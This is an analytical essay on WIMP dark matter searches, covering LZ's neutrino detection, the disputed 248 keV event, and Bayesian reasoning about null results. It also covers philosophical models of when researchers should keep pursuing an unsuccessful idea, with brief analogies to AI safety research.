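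### Signals from space

Indirect searches look for what WIMPs would produce when they annihilate in space. Their target is the annihilation rate implied by freeze-out, 2 to 3 × 10⁻²⁶ cm³/s. Astronomers using the Fermi gamma-ray telescope have found no clear signal from dwarf galaxies, which have a lot of dark matter and few other sources of gamma rays. Under common assumptions, this rules out the freeze-out rate for WIMPs lighter than roughly 100 GeV. Fermi records more gamma rays from the centre of the Milky Way than models predict. Lisa Goodenough and Hooper suggested in 2009 that annihilating dark matter might be the cause, but many faint, fast-spinning neutron stars could produce the same glow, and the cause is still disputed. In November 2025 Tomonori Totani of the University of Tokyo reported a separate halo of gamma rays with energies near 20 GeV, and attributed it to WIMPs of about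 500 to 800 GeV. Those WIMPs would have to annihilate at 20 to 30 times the freeze-out rate, which fits poorly with both the usual account of their origin and the lack of a clear signal from dwarf galaxies.

### The neutrino fog

A null search means little if the detector would have missed a real signal. Experimenters usually check this with neutron sources, but in December 2025 the LZ team reported a more convincing test, using neutrinos from boron-8 decays in the Sun. These neutrinos can bounce off a whole xenon nucleus much as a WIMP would. *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the recoils closely resemble those from a 5.5 GeV WIMP.

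The team recorded 546 days of data and kept 417 after removing unstable periods and the aftermath of large energy deposits. It looked for very weak recoils, of 1 to 6 keV, and expected 20.6 neutrino events plus 6.6 chance pairings of unrelated flashes. To guard against bias, the team planted fake events in the raw data without telling the analysts how many. One fake survived the selection, and 19 real events remained after the team removed it.

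That is fewer than the 27 expected, but the neutrino prediction was uncertain by seven to nine events, so the two are compatible. The neutrino signal had a significance of 4.5 sigma, against 2.64 for PandaX-4T and 2.73 for XENONnT the year before. (The XENONnT team has since presented newer neutrino results. *Dark matter experiment catches quietest neutrinos ever measured* (Howlett, 2026) describes its detection of neutrinos striking electrons.) The search found no sign of WIMPs between 3 and 9 GeV. Its limit ran from 2.9 × 10⁻⁴² cm² at 3 GeV to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ cm² at 9 GeV, and was the strictest in the world above 5 GeV.

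Scott Kravitz, who coordinates LZ's analysis, told Berkeley Lab (2025) that it was particularly powerful to find the predicted rate of something "fully out of our control". He is right, at least for light WIMPs, because LZ's detection of solar neutrinos shows that xenon detectors can detect weak nuclear recoils.

No shielding can stop these neutrinos, so they are also a background. Physicists call the region where neutrinos start to hide a WIMP signal the neutrino fog. A detector in the fog improves only slowly, because its team has to find a small surplus on top of an imperfectly known number of neutrinos. So far this affects only light WIMPs. Ann Wang, who co-led the analysis, said that for a WIMP of about 100 proton masses, neutrinos are still far from being a significant background. Neutrinos therefore don't yet explain why no one has found heavier WIMPs, and they aren't yet a reason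 to think the method has reached its limit.

### The event of 16 June 2023

LZ's best hint came at much higher energy. The team had concentrated on recoils of a few keV to a few tens of keV, which the simplest WIMPs should mostly cause. In an analysis announced on 1 September 2026, it re-examined 220 days of data from March 2023 to April 2024, an exposure of 2.84 tonne-years, and looked at recoils up to about 270 keV.

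The search found one anomalous event, which Di Mauro (2026) describes in *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge*. The recoil energy was 248 ± 23 (statistical) ± 23 (systematic) keV. The event happened well inside the xenon, and the ratio of its flashes fitted a nuclear recoil far better than a typical electron recoil. Technicians had removed a radioactive cobalt source from the opposite side of the detector 25 minutes earlier, but the team found no link between the source and the event, and no other fault at the time.

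The team expected only 0.0106 background events in the part of the data where the event lies, so the chance of background producing at least one there is about 1%. The event's position within that region is also especially WIMP-like. For the kinds of WIMP that fit it best, the significance reaches 3.4 sigma, which means background would look this much like a signal about once in 3,000 tries. But the team tested dozens of possible interactions over a range of masses, which makes an accidental fit more likely. Allowing for this lowers the overall significance to 2.6 sigma.

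The team called it the most compelling hint LZ has produced but did not claim a discovery. LZ physicist Kimberly Palladino said in a University of Oxford announcement that it would take more data to tell a signal from a new background. An earlier LZ search of the same energies found no significant excess, but it had only about a third of the exposure and would most likely have recorded no such events if the true rate is one per 2.84 tonne-years.

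### Why it is an awkward fit for a WIMP

A heavy enough WIMP could cause a 248 keV recoil by ordinary elastic scattering. The trouble is that it should also have caused many weaker ones. Few WIMPs move fast enough to deliver so much energy, and the nucleus gets in the way as well. The momentum transferred is

q = √(2m_A E)

which for 248 keV is about 0.25 GeV. That corresponds to a distance of 0.8 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), several times smaller than the radius of a xenon nucleus. The protons and neutrons then no longer respond together, and Di Mauro puts the loss at a factor of nearly 4,000. A WIMP common enough to give one event up there would flood the detector with events at lower energies, where LZ sees only background. For a WIMP of 1,000 GeV with this simplest interaction, the team's own fit gives a significance of zero.

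Other WIMPs do better. If the interaction depends on the spin of the nucleus, the penalty at high energy is different and the local significance is 2.7 sigma. It rises to between 3.3 and 3.4 sigma for inelastic dark matter, in which the WIMP has to turn into a slightly heavier partner as it scatters. The energy for this comes from its motion. For an energy cost δ, the slowest WIMP that can cause a recoil of energy E has a speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, of

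v_min = (m_A E/μ + δ)/q

Weak recoils are common when δ is zero, because even slow WIMPs can cause them. But q is small in a weak recoil, so if δ is a few hundred keV, only very fast WIMPs can cause one and almost none occur.

One candidate of this kind is the higgsino, the supersymmetric WIMP with a predicted mass of about 1.1 TeV. The theory fixes its mass and interaction strength, so only δ can be adjusted, and Di Mauro finds that δ must be about 377 keV to explain the event. By the formula above, the WIMP would then need a speed of about 795 km/s. On Di Mauro's standard assumptions, the fastest WIMPs that the galaxy's gravity can hold would hit the Earth at about 794 km/s, and slightly faster in June. The higgsino therefore explains the event only if δ is just large enough to make such collisions nearly impossible. This is possible, but the prediction then depends heavily on the fastest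 part of the dark matter's speed distribution, which astronomers know poorly.

The event also shows how much a limit depends on the type of interaction. Di Mauro also considers a 1 TeV inelastic WIMP with a cross-section of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴³ cm², thousands of times higher than LZ allows for an elastic WIMP of that mass. It remains possible because hardly any of its encounters with nuclei have enough energy for it to scatter.

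Many models can fit a single event, and the particle need not be a WIMP. One of the many theory papers that followed, *Fermionic Dark Matter Absorption and the High-Energy Event in LUX-ZEPLIN* (Lou and Lu, 2026), gets the same recoil from a nucleus absorbing a particle about a quarter as heavy as a proton.

### The dispute over the background

The case for a signal depends on that figure of 0.0106. Bandyopadhyay, Ramasamy and TP argued in October 2026 that nobody outside LZ can tell from the published information whether it is right.

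The event's two flashes correspond to about 4,892 photons and 269 electrons. An ordinary 70 keV electron recoil would yield the same combined number of photons and electrons, but many more of them would be electrons. About 72% of the freed electrons normally recombine at that energy, but 94% would have had to recombine to produce this event. In LZ's public simulation, the chance of such a recoil losing enough charge to land in the event's region is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. From that probability, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues calculate that electron recoils contribute 0.00018 events to the background.

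A probability that small lies far out in the tail of a distribution, while calibration mostly measures the middle. So they constructed other distributions with exactly the same mean, variance and skewness, and nearly the same 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and compared the tails:

| Largest shift in those percentiles | Chance of landing in the region | Expected electron-recoil events |
|---|---|---|
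| none (LZ's public model) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00018 |
| 0.23% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0024 |
| 0.59% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.018 |
| 1.08% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.096 |

With a shift of about half a percent, electron recoils alone would match the whole background that the LZ team quotes. In the last row, the chance of at least one background event would be about 10%, so a single event would be weak evidence of dark matter.

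The LZ team had anticipated part of this objection. It argued that a heavy tail should also produce events between the odd one and the main band of electron recoils, and there are none. But Bandyopadhyay and colleagues calculate that even their heavy-tailed distributions predict well under one event in that gap, so the absence of events there is weak evidence against a heavy tail. The event's other properties also do little to show which kind of recoil it was. The LZ team reports that the timing of the first flash is compatible with either an electron or a nuclear recoil.

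The team also says it left one uncertainty of this sort out of its statistics. It concerns rare decays of xenon-124 and iodine-125 that release 64 and 67 keV, close to the 70 keV in question. Strong recombination makes an electron recoil look like a nuclear one, and the 2024 search had already found unusually strong recombination in xenon-124 decays. *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure* called this "a noteworthy new background".

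None of this shows that LZ's number is wrong. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues present their distributions as mathematical counterexamples and do not claim that xenon behaves like any of them. They also used a public version of the simulation, which may differ from the one LZ ran, and the LZ team may have unpublished calibration data that exclude the heavier tails. But on the published evidence, they are correct in their narrower objection that the quoted uncertainty of 0.0008 does not cover the possibility that the tail has the wrong shape.

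LZ should be able to test the worst cases. If it calibrated with about 180,000 electron recoils of the right energy and none landed in the event's region, the chance of such a recoil landing there would be below 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 90% confidence. Confirming the original 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ directly would take about a hundred times as many recoils.

More searching would help too. *Model-Independent Sideband Constraints on Inelastic Dark Matter at the LZ High-Recoil Candidate* (2026) shows that inelastic dark matter with δ above about 330 keV should also cause recoils between 271 and 800 keV, just beyond the range the team examined. A search there would strongly test the higgsino in particular. *Boosted or Inelastic?* (2026) considers the alternative that some process accelerated the dark matter to unusual speeds. Most versions of that explanation would give a larger share of weak recoils, so a few more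 events could begin to separate the two explanations.

LZ has another year of data, up to April 2025, but its December 2025 analysis of those data covered only recoils below 6 keV. At one event per 2.84 tonne-years, the full data set should contain about one more event, with a 37% chance of none. The team plans to have 1,000 days of data by 2028, which should bring three or four more events at that rate, with about a 3% chance of none. If the true rate is a third as high, which one event can't exclude, the chance of none by then is about 30%. XENONnT, a detector of similar size, has about 600 days of data by Liu's count. LZ, XENONnT and PandaX-4T appear not to have released any follow-up at these energies by early December 2026.

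## How much should a null search lower confidence?

How much a null search should lower confidence depends on how much of the hypothesis the search could have tested. Physicists mostly agree about which WIMPs the detectors have excluded, but they disagree about how many kinds of WIMP were possible to begin with. The same limits can therefore lead one physicist to consider the idea nearly ruled out and another to consider it still plausible.

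### The arithmetic of a null result

Suppose a physicist gives credence p to the hypothesis that dark matter consists of WIMPs, and a search would catch a fraction f of the possible versions, with more plausible versions counting for more. Before the search there are three possibilities:

- WIMPs exist and the search will find them, with probability pf.
- WIMPs exist and the search will miss them, with probability p(1 − f).
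- Dark matter is something else, with probability 1 − p.

A null result removes the first possibility. The other two add up to 1 − pf, so the new credence is

p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)

A null result multiplies the odds on WIMPs by 1 − f. The chance that the next search succeeds is the current credence in WIMPs times the fraction of the remaining versions it covers.

In this illustrative example, p is 0.6, spread evenly over ten powers of ten in cross-section, from 10⁻⁴⁰ down to 10⁻⁵⁰ cm². Detectors have excluded the top eight, roughly the distance from the 1987 Homestake limit to LZ's. So f is 0.8, and credence falls to 0.12/0.52, or 0.23. The planned XLZD detector should add about one more power of ten, according to *Charting Dark Matter down to the neutrino floor/fog in the 2HD+a scenario* (2026). That is half of the remaining range, so XLZD would have a 12% chance of detecting a WIMP. Another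 null would lower credence to 0.13.

If the same 0.6 is spread evenly over twenty powers of ten, the first eight make up only 40% of the range, and excluding them lowers credence only to 0.47.

| Powers of ten excluded | Credence, range of ten | Chance that the next one succeeds | Credence, range of twenty | Chance that the next one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 6% | 0.60 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 8% | 0.55 | 3% |
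| 8 | 0.23 | 12% | 0.47 | 4% |
| 9 | 0.13 | 13% | 0.45 | 4% |

With either range, each null makes the next search slightly *more* likely to succeed, even though WIMPs themselves have become less likely. This happens because the unsearched range shrinks faster than the credence does. (It depends on the even spread, and on each new detector covering a full power of ten.)

A physicist who adopts the longer range, because WIMPs might scatter far more feebly than anyone has tested, can stay fairly confident in them after eight nulls but should give the next detector only a 4% chance of detecting them. Nobody can consistently use the longer range to defend the hypothesis and the shorter one to promote the detector.

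### Where does the range end?

The dispute is therefore largely about the lower end of the range, and Feng supplies an argument for each side. Freeze-out requires a minimum rate of annihilation, which "typically" implies a minimum rate of scattering too. But Feng also says some WIMP theories have "almost arbitrarily small cross sections". Both statements are true, but they don't settle how much credence the atypical theories deserve.

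Particles that interact through the weak force itself also should not be arbitrarily hard to detect, because quantum effects make them scatter a little even when the simplest ways of scattering are unavailable. Arakawa and Tait (2022), in *Is a Miracle-less WIMP Ruled out?*, put this residual cross-section at 10⁻⁴⁷ to 10⁻⁴⁸ cm² for the particle they studied.

Spreading credence evenly with no lower end would make f zero for any detector anyone could build, so no null result would ever count against WIMPs. Anyone who thinks the searches have taught physicists something about WIMPs has to put most of their credence above some lower end, even if they never say where it is.

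The possible WIMPs need not be spread evenly across cross-sections, either. Peskin's 2007 forecast put the cross-section at 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10⁻⁴⁴ cm². Suppose a physicist with p = 0.6 had trusted that forecast enough to put 90% of the possible WIMPs above 10⁻⁴⁵ cm². Detectors had searched that range by 2013, at least for WIMPs of a few tens of GeV, so this physicist's credence should have fallen to about 0.13 before LZ started running. The same null results should lower confidence more for physicists who made confident forecasts than for those who never said what they expected.

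### Which WIMPs are left?

Null searches have counted most heavily against the simplest WIMPs. A WIMP that scatters by exchanging a Z boson at full strength, such as the sneutrino, the supersymmetric partner of the neutrino, should have been detected long ago. Feng notes that at any mass near the weak scale, either too few sneutrinos would have survived the early universe or detectors would have seen them.

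The 2017 review by Arcadi and colleagues found that the limits had ruled out WIMPs that interact through ordinary Z exchange, even those with half the Z's mass. WIMPs with half the mass of the particle they exchange can often escape such limits, because a resonance makes pairs of them annihilate much more readily. A very weak coupling then gives the right amount of dark matter while causing little scattering.

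WIMPs that are their own antiparticles can still interact through the Z boson, but not in the way that makes all the protons and neutrons in a nucleus respond together. Their interaction depends instead on the nucleus's spin, and most of the spins inside a nucleus cancel in pairs. Arcadi and colleagues expected such WIMPs, with masses of a few hundred GeV, to remain possible even if the next generation of detectors found nothing.

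Models in which WIMPs scatter through the Higgs boson remained viable for longer, but little of their parameter space is left. In 2017, these WIMPs could still match the observed density of dark matter if their mass was about 63 GeV, half that of the Higgs, or above about 1 TeV. The review predicted that null results from XENON1T and LZ would rule out the lower mass. LZ's best limit is now about a hundred times lower than the LUX limit the review used. In their 2024 sequel, subtitled "Endgame?", Arcadi and colleagues concluded that upcoming data would "fully or nearly" exclude the simplest models below 1 TeV. Theorists could still avoid these limits by making the WIMP heavier, assuming the early universe expanded differently, or adding more new particles.

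The models with added particles often survive only for unusual parameter values. One that the sequel examined adds a new force and a second Higgs-like particle. It is viable only for WIMPs above 500 GeV, and in the vast majority of the surviving cases the WIMP has about half the mass of the second Higgs. That ratio could occur by chance, but few people would have expected it beforehand, so a count of surviving models overstates how much credence has survived.

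The nearly pure higgsino has survived null searches better. Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells (2025), in *Chasing higgsino dark matter at colliders in the neutrino fog era*, call it "perhaps one of the last minimal and viable WIMP scenarios". Gamma-ray observations have ruled out its closest alternative, the wino (the partner of the W boson). At about 1.1 TeV, the higgsino is too heavy for LHC searches, which reach only about 200 GeV.

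A higgsino scatters through the Higgs boson only if it is slightly mixed with gauginos, the partners of the force-carrying particles. The mixing shrinks as the gauginos get heavier, so LZ's failure to see this scattering sets a minimum for their masses. Assuming, as is common, that the gaugino masses were equal at very high energies, Bhattiprolu and colleagues find that the gluon's partner must weigh at least 5.5 TeV, more than twice the LHC's limit, and at least 15 TeV in many versions of the model.

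The gaugino masses also have an upper limit of a few tens of thousands of TeV. Above it, the higgsino would have a twin less than about 200 keV heavier and could turn into this twin by exchanging a Z boson with a nucleus, which detectors would already have picked up. No experiment has tested the wide range of masses between the two limits. If an XLZD run of 1,000 tonne-years found no signal, the minimum mass for the gluon's partner would rise to between 8 and 100 TeV, depending on the version, and most of the range would remain untested.

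It would also bring the search to the edge of the neutrino fog. For WIMPs of 100 to 1,200 GeV, LZ's limit is less than four times the level at which neutrinos start to hamper a 5-sigma discovery, though more than ten times the level at which they hamper an exclusion. Detectors improve only slowly in the fog, so the later rows of the table will be much more expensive than the earlier ones. Planned gamma-ray telescopes may have a better chance of detecting the higgsino, if dark matter is dense enough at the centre of the galaxy.

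### "Are WIMPs dead?"

Feng wrote in 2021 that rumours of the death of WIMPs "have been greatly exaggerated". He went through the regions of a simple supersymmetric theory that give the right amount of dark matter. The region that needs partners of the electron and its relatives to weigh less than 100 GeV was largely excluded. Another, in which the neutralino is a mixture of bino and higgsino, was partly excluded. A third, in which the partner of the tau particle weighs nearly the same as the neutralino and helps it to annihilate, was untouched, and both particles could weigh up to 600 GeV without being detected at the LHC. Feng also listed ways to get more WIMP candidates by dropping assumptions.

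Feng is right that nobody has excluded WIMPs. But a hypothesis can lose most of its credence without being excluded, as in the ten-power example, and a list of models that haven't been excluded doesn't show how much credence they started with. Since he wrote, LZ's results have also tightly constrained his second region. A higgsino that makes up the dark matter now has to be nearly pure, unless separate contributions to its scattering happen to cancel.

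Arcadi and colleagues are more pessimistic about the simple models, but their sequel reaches a similar conclusion. They write that some WIMPs will survive null results from every kind of search, and that "a further step in sensitivity reach is needed to falsify the WIMP paradigm". They also write that the way the different searches complement one another supports the paradigm's "allure". This complementarity is a good reason to look for WIMPs, but it does not make them any more likely to exist.

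Arakawa and Tait went furthest in dropping assumptions, giving up the WIMP miracle but keeping the weak interactions. Their particle is neutral and comes with charged particles of nearly the same mass. With ordinary freeze-out it would need to weigh about 2 TeV, but gamma-ray data from dwarf galaxies exclude masses from about 80 GeV to 3 TeV. Heavier versions remain possible if something unusual in the early universe changed how many of the particles were left, and they deliberately don't specify what. They concede that whether WIMPs are still viable "reflects choices as to how to define terms as much as physics".

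The choice of definition also affects the credence. Much of the reason for believing in WIMPs was that freeze-out gave the right density, so a physicist who drops that requirement cannot keep the credence it justified. Suppose, again for illustration, that the original 0.6 was made up of 0.5 for WIMPs that froze out normally and 0.1 for all others. If searches have covered 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, 0.05 and 0.07 are left, and the total credence after rescaling is 0.23. More than half of that is now in the second group, which there was less reason to expect.

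### Did theorists move the goalposts?

In the ten-power example, theorists could legitimately lower the predicted cross-section by a factor of 10,000. The middle of the range starts at 10⁻⁴⁵ cm². Once searches have ruled out the top eight powers, the middle of what remains is 10⁻⁴⁹ cm². But it would be wrong to lower the prediction and keep the old credence. Physicists rarely publish their credences, so it is hard to check whether they have done this.

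It is easier to check whether a surviving model predates the limits it now escapes. The higgsino does, since it comes with supersymmetry. So does Arakawa and Tait's particle, which they took from a 2006 paper on "minimal dark matter". The estimate of 10⁻⁴⁷ to 10⁻⁴⁸ cm² for its residual scattering dates from 2010, when the best limit was about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ cm². Detectors were then thousands of times too insensitive to test that estimate, so nobody chose it to fall below LZ's limit.

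Other models did come from attempts to get around a null result. Feng describes two that began with DAMA's disputed signal. Inelastic dark matter that needs around 100 keV to scatter could hit the iodine in DAMA's crystals but hardly ever the lighter germanium in CDMS. Isospin-violating dark matter couples differently to protons and neutrons. If its coupling to a neutron is −0.7 times its coupling to a proton, the total for a xenon nucleus with 54 protons and 77 neutrons is 54 − 0.7 × 77, which is almost zero, compared with 131 for an ordinary WIMP. Natural xenon contains several isotopes, so the cancellation is never perfect, but it can still make a detector thousands of times less sensitive.

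Feng points out that many theories predict unequal couplings and that experimenters assume equal ones mainly for convenience, so unequal couplings are not suspicious in themselves. But no theory on his list of examples singles out −0.7. Physicists arrived at that value by working out what would make a xenon detector insensitive to the particle. A null result from xenon is therefore almost no evidence about such a particle, and physicists should have given it very little credence to begin with. Theorists built both models to defend a positive signal, which is a better motive than defending WIMPs when there is no signal at all.

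WIMPs that interact through a pseudoscalar, a particle whose quantum state flips sign in a mirror, are harder to classify. They hardly scatter at the low speeds of dark matter in the galaxy, which puts many of them inside the neutrino fog. *Charting Dark Matter down to the neutrino floor/fog in the 2HD+a scenario* stresses that this happens "without fine-tuning", and the suppression does follow from the type of particle rather than from a carefully chosen number. But the 2017 review had already listed this model among those that partially evade direct detection, and the null results are an obvious reason for theorists to be interested in it. Still, the model makes predictions elsewhere, including particles at the LHC that travel a measurable distance before they decay.

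The date a model was proposed is only a rough guide. A particle is no less likely to exist because someone thought of it late, and an old model can survive because someone chose a new mass or coupling for it. The date matters mainly because people who already know the limit are poor judges of how plausible they would have found a model if they hadn't known it.

The same caution applies to models that fit a positive result. Within weeks of LZ's announcement, Roy, Schwaller and Wagner (2026), in *Interpreting the High-Recoil LUX-ZEPLIN Event*, offered two supersymmetric explanations of the 248 keV event. One uses the inelastic higgsino, which was already in the literature, with the energy needed to scatter set to a few hundred keV. The other uses a neutralino of about 500 GeV whose scattering through the Higgs must nearly cancel and whose density is right because of a resonance. Both can produce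 the event, but Roy and colleagues chose the numbers after seeing it, so the fit alone is little evidence for either. The two explanations also predict different numbers of recoils at other energies, and these predictions were made before the data that will test them.

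## When is it reasonable to keep working on an idea that has not paid off?

A researcher can reasonably keep working on an idea they no longer believe, as long as more work could still succeed and other people are working on rival ideas. How many people should stay depends on how likely the idea still is to be right and how much each extra person adds. Philosophers have built simple models of this, and economists have measured how hard it is to get scientists to switch topics.

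### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* describes accepting a theory as choosing it over its competitors and treating it "as if it were true". Pursuing a theory only means working on it. Laudan thought that scientists could reasonably pursue a young theory that was solving problems quickly, even if an older rival had solved more in total.

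Scientists have long worked on theories they did not accept. Whitt (2023), in *Theory Pursuit*, describes nineteenth-century chemists who spent years developing John Dalton's atomic theory while declining to accept it. A physicist who builds a xenon detector while giving WIMPs a credence of 0.2 is in a similar position.

The distinction does not explain why anyone *should* work on the less likely idea. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, points out that a lone researcher who wants the truth would do better to work on the best-supported theory, since work on a false theory mostly produces more falsehoods. Working on the less likely theory makes sense only when enough colleagues are already working on the likelier one.

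### Progress, degeneration and stagnation

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by its record. He divided a programme into a hard core, which its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of assumptions that they can adjust. For WIMPs, the hard core might be that dark matter consists of weakly interacting particles left over from the early universe. The belt would include assumptions about their mass, cross-section and the way they scatter. When a prediction fails, researchers adjust the belt. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the adjusted versions make new predictions and at least some of these come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only accommodate results already known.

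WIMP research has a mixed record by this standard. Some surviving candidates, including the higgsino, make predictions that nobody has tested yet, so researchers have done more than adjust the theory after the fact. But no prediction specific to WIMPs has come true. Lakatos required only occasional confirmation and set no deadline, which led his critic Paul Feyerabend to ask, "why not wait a bit longer?" Lakatos's rule therefore can't be used to decide whether forty years is too long.

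Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, tries to fill this gap with a third, neutral category. A programme is stagnant if it meets four criteria:

1. Its own researchers regard the lack of empirical success as a problem and no longer call the programme progressive.
2. No rival programme is making the progress that it lacks.
3. Something outside the researchers' control, such as the limits of technology or money, prevents progress, and the theory and methods are not at fault.
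4. The question is too important to abandon.

Branahl's main examples of stagnation are theories of quantum gravity and of particles far too heavy for any foreseeable collider. He counts versions of supersymmetry as degenerating if existing colliders have excluded them. Most WIMPs don't qualify as stagnant either, because they fail the third criterion. Physicists have built detectors that test them, and the tests have come out negative. WIMPs hidden deep in the neutrino fog would come closer to qualifying.

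The fourth criterion is a poor guide to whether an idea deserves its resources. Branahl's signs of importance include strong social support, extended funding and many active young researchers, and a fashionable idea with no merit would have all three. He thinks theorists can reasonably carry on with a stagnant programme, but he suggests that funders of the proposed Future Circular Collider, which would cost about $20 billion, might "watch and wait" until the field shows signs of progress.

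An AI safety researcher could similarly argue that a method can't get a fair test until AI systems are more advanced. This may be true, but someone could say the same about a method that will never work. The argument is stronger if the researcher also says which future test would count as fair.

### How many people should stay?

Kitcher treated the division of researchers between rival ideas as a problem of allocating a limited workforce, and Michael Strevens later developed the approach. Suppose that 100 researchers can work on idea A, with a credence of 0.7, or on idea B, with a credence of 0.3, and that exactly one of the two is true. If n people work on the true idea, they succeed with probability n/(n + 10). Ten people would have an even chance and 100 would have a 91% chance, so each new person adds less than the one before. With a people on A and b on B, the chance that the community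 succeeds is

0.7 × a/(a + 10) + 0.3 × b/(b + 10)

If all 100 work on A, this is 64%. The hundredth person on A then adds only about 0.06 percentage points, whereas the first person to try B would add 2.7. People should keep moving to B until one more person would add the same amount to either side, which happens when

0.7/(a + 10)² = 0.3/(b + 10)²

Taking square roots, (a + 10)/(b + 10) is about 1.53, so the best split is about 62 to 38.

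| How researchers divide | On A | On B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works on the likelier idea | 100 | 0 | 64% |
| Everyone maximises their own chance of a prize | 74 | 26 | 83% |
| Best split | 62 | 38 | 84% |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 83% |

The second row shows Kitcher's most surprising result. Suppose the researchers care only about winning a prize, and everyone working on the successful idea has an equal chance of getting it. A less crowded idea then gives each researcher better odds, so some switch to B, and the community does almost as well as it could. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, makes a similar case for the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first.

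Now suppose that new results reverse the credences, so that A falls to 0.3 and B rises to 0.7. The best split reverses too, so A should lose nearly two fifths of its researchers and keep about 38. In this example, an idea should have no researchers only when its credence falls below about 1%.

Moving nobody would also reduce the chance of success surprisingly little. With 62 people still on A and 38 on B, it would be 81%, compared with 84% for the new best split. If everyone moved to B, it would be 64%. But if all 100 had started on A and stayed there, it would be only 27%. Staying put is dangerous mainly in a field that has neglected the alternatives, as physicists arguably did when they used "dark matter" and "WIMPs" interchangeably.

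The same formula applies to the earlier illustration, in which null results across eight powers of ten lowered credence in WIMPs from 0.6 to 0.23. If a single rival idea had the remaining credence, the number of researchers on WIMPs should fall from 56 to 32. After a ninth power of ten, with credence at 0.13, it should fall to 23.

These numbers depend heavily on how much a few people can achieve. If we replace the 10 in the formula with 100, so that it takes a hundred people to have an even chance, the best split is 81 to 19. If we replace it with 1,000, everyone should work on A. Ideas that need large teams therefore justify more concentration than ideas that a handful of people can test. This partly defends physicists, who need hundreds of people to run one xenon detector, but it is a weaker defence of AI safety researchers, who can often test an idea in small groups.

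Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people have joined. If everyone works on method A, one person who switches to method B can't accomplish anything alone, so nobody switches, even though the community would benefit if twenty people moved together. He suggests that laboratory heads who can take their whole group with them would help. A funder could do the same by paying for a new group from the start.

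Kitcher's favourable result about ambition also assumes that researchers know how many people are working on each idea. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally promising projects, one of which needed more people. The scientists were placed on a 35-by-35 grid with wraparound edges and could see only the choices of those within a set distance. When they could see everyone, they divided themselves well between the projects. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. A field can thus concentrate on the easy problems even if nobody is biased, because researchers don't know what others are working on.

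*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that rewarding scientists for being first also discourages them from repeating one another's experiments, because they get little credit for coming second. WIMP searches and AI safety both depend on people willing to check someone else's result.

### Keeping rivals alive for a time

In Kitcher's model, researchers know the odds. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled researchers who have to learn the odds by trying things out. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains his model with doctors who choose between an old drug, which they know works half the time, and a new one. In Zollman's simulations, the new drug works 50.1% of the time, but nobody knows this. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug currently looks better, and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.

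If all the doctors share all their results, an unlucky run can turn the whole group against the new drug. They then stop prescribing it, so they never discover the mistake. Groups with fewer links between doctors learn more slowly but are more often right, because a few members keep trying the new drug for longer. Zollman found that stubbornness can have the same benefit. But when his simulated scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups never agreed. Groups benefit from testing several options for a time and then choosing among them based on the evidence.

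Rosenstock and colleagues found that the benefit of communicating less is fragile. In a model with six doctors who each treat 1,000 patients per round, it shrinks to about two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time, and disappears at 53%. They conclude that cutting communication is bad advice, but the benefit of temporary diversity persisted across the models.

Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in roughly this way. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that bacteria could not live in the human stomach. Most researchers then abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the bacterium responsible poorly. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers.

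Palmer's study could easily have missed the signal, even though it looked like a strong null search. LZ is much less likely to have made a similar mistake with light WIMPs, because it detected solar neutrinos. Tests of AI safety methods seldom include such a check, so a field that drops a method after one influential negative result is more likely to repeat Palmer's error.

Zollman's model also suits AI safety methods better than Kitcher's does. Two rival particles can't each make up all the dark matter, but two methods can both work, and researchers may need many trials to find out which works slightly better.

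### Why scientists rarely move this easily

In these models, changing topic costs researchers nothing. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated the cost in practice using calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which often uses such calls to direct money to neglected topics. Myers examined how scientists' willingness to apply varied with the money on offer and with how similar the new topic was to their earlier papers.

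Similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more than money. Persuading a scientist to accept a topic one standard deviation further from their past work took about four times as much funding. An earlier version of the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the figure as an extra $1 million a year. This is a small change of topic. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine and next testing a vaccine against a relative of HIV, both also on monkeys.

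Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and that specialised knowledge is hard to transfer. So people may stay with a disappointing idea because they would be much less productive elsewhere, whether or not they still favour it. This is a third explanation for slow change, besides favouritism and a search that is still worth continuing. New doctoral students have invested less, so their choices are better evidence of what researchers in a field think of an idea. Switching may also be easier for AI safety researchers, many of whom need little equipment beyond access to models and computing power.

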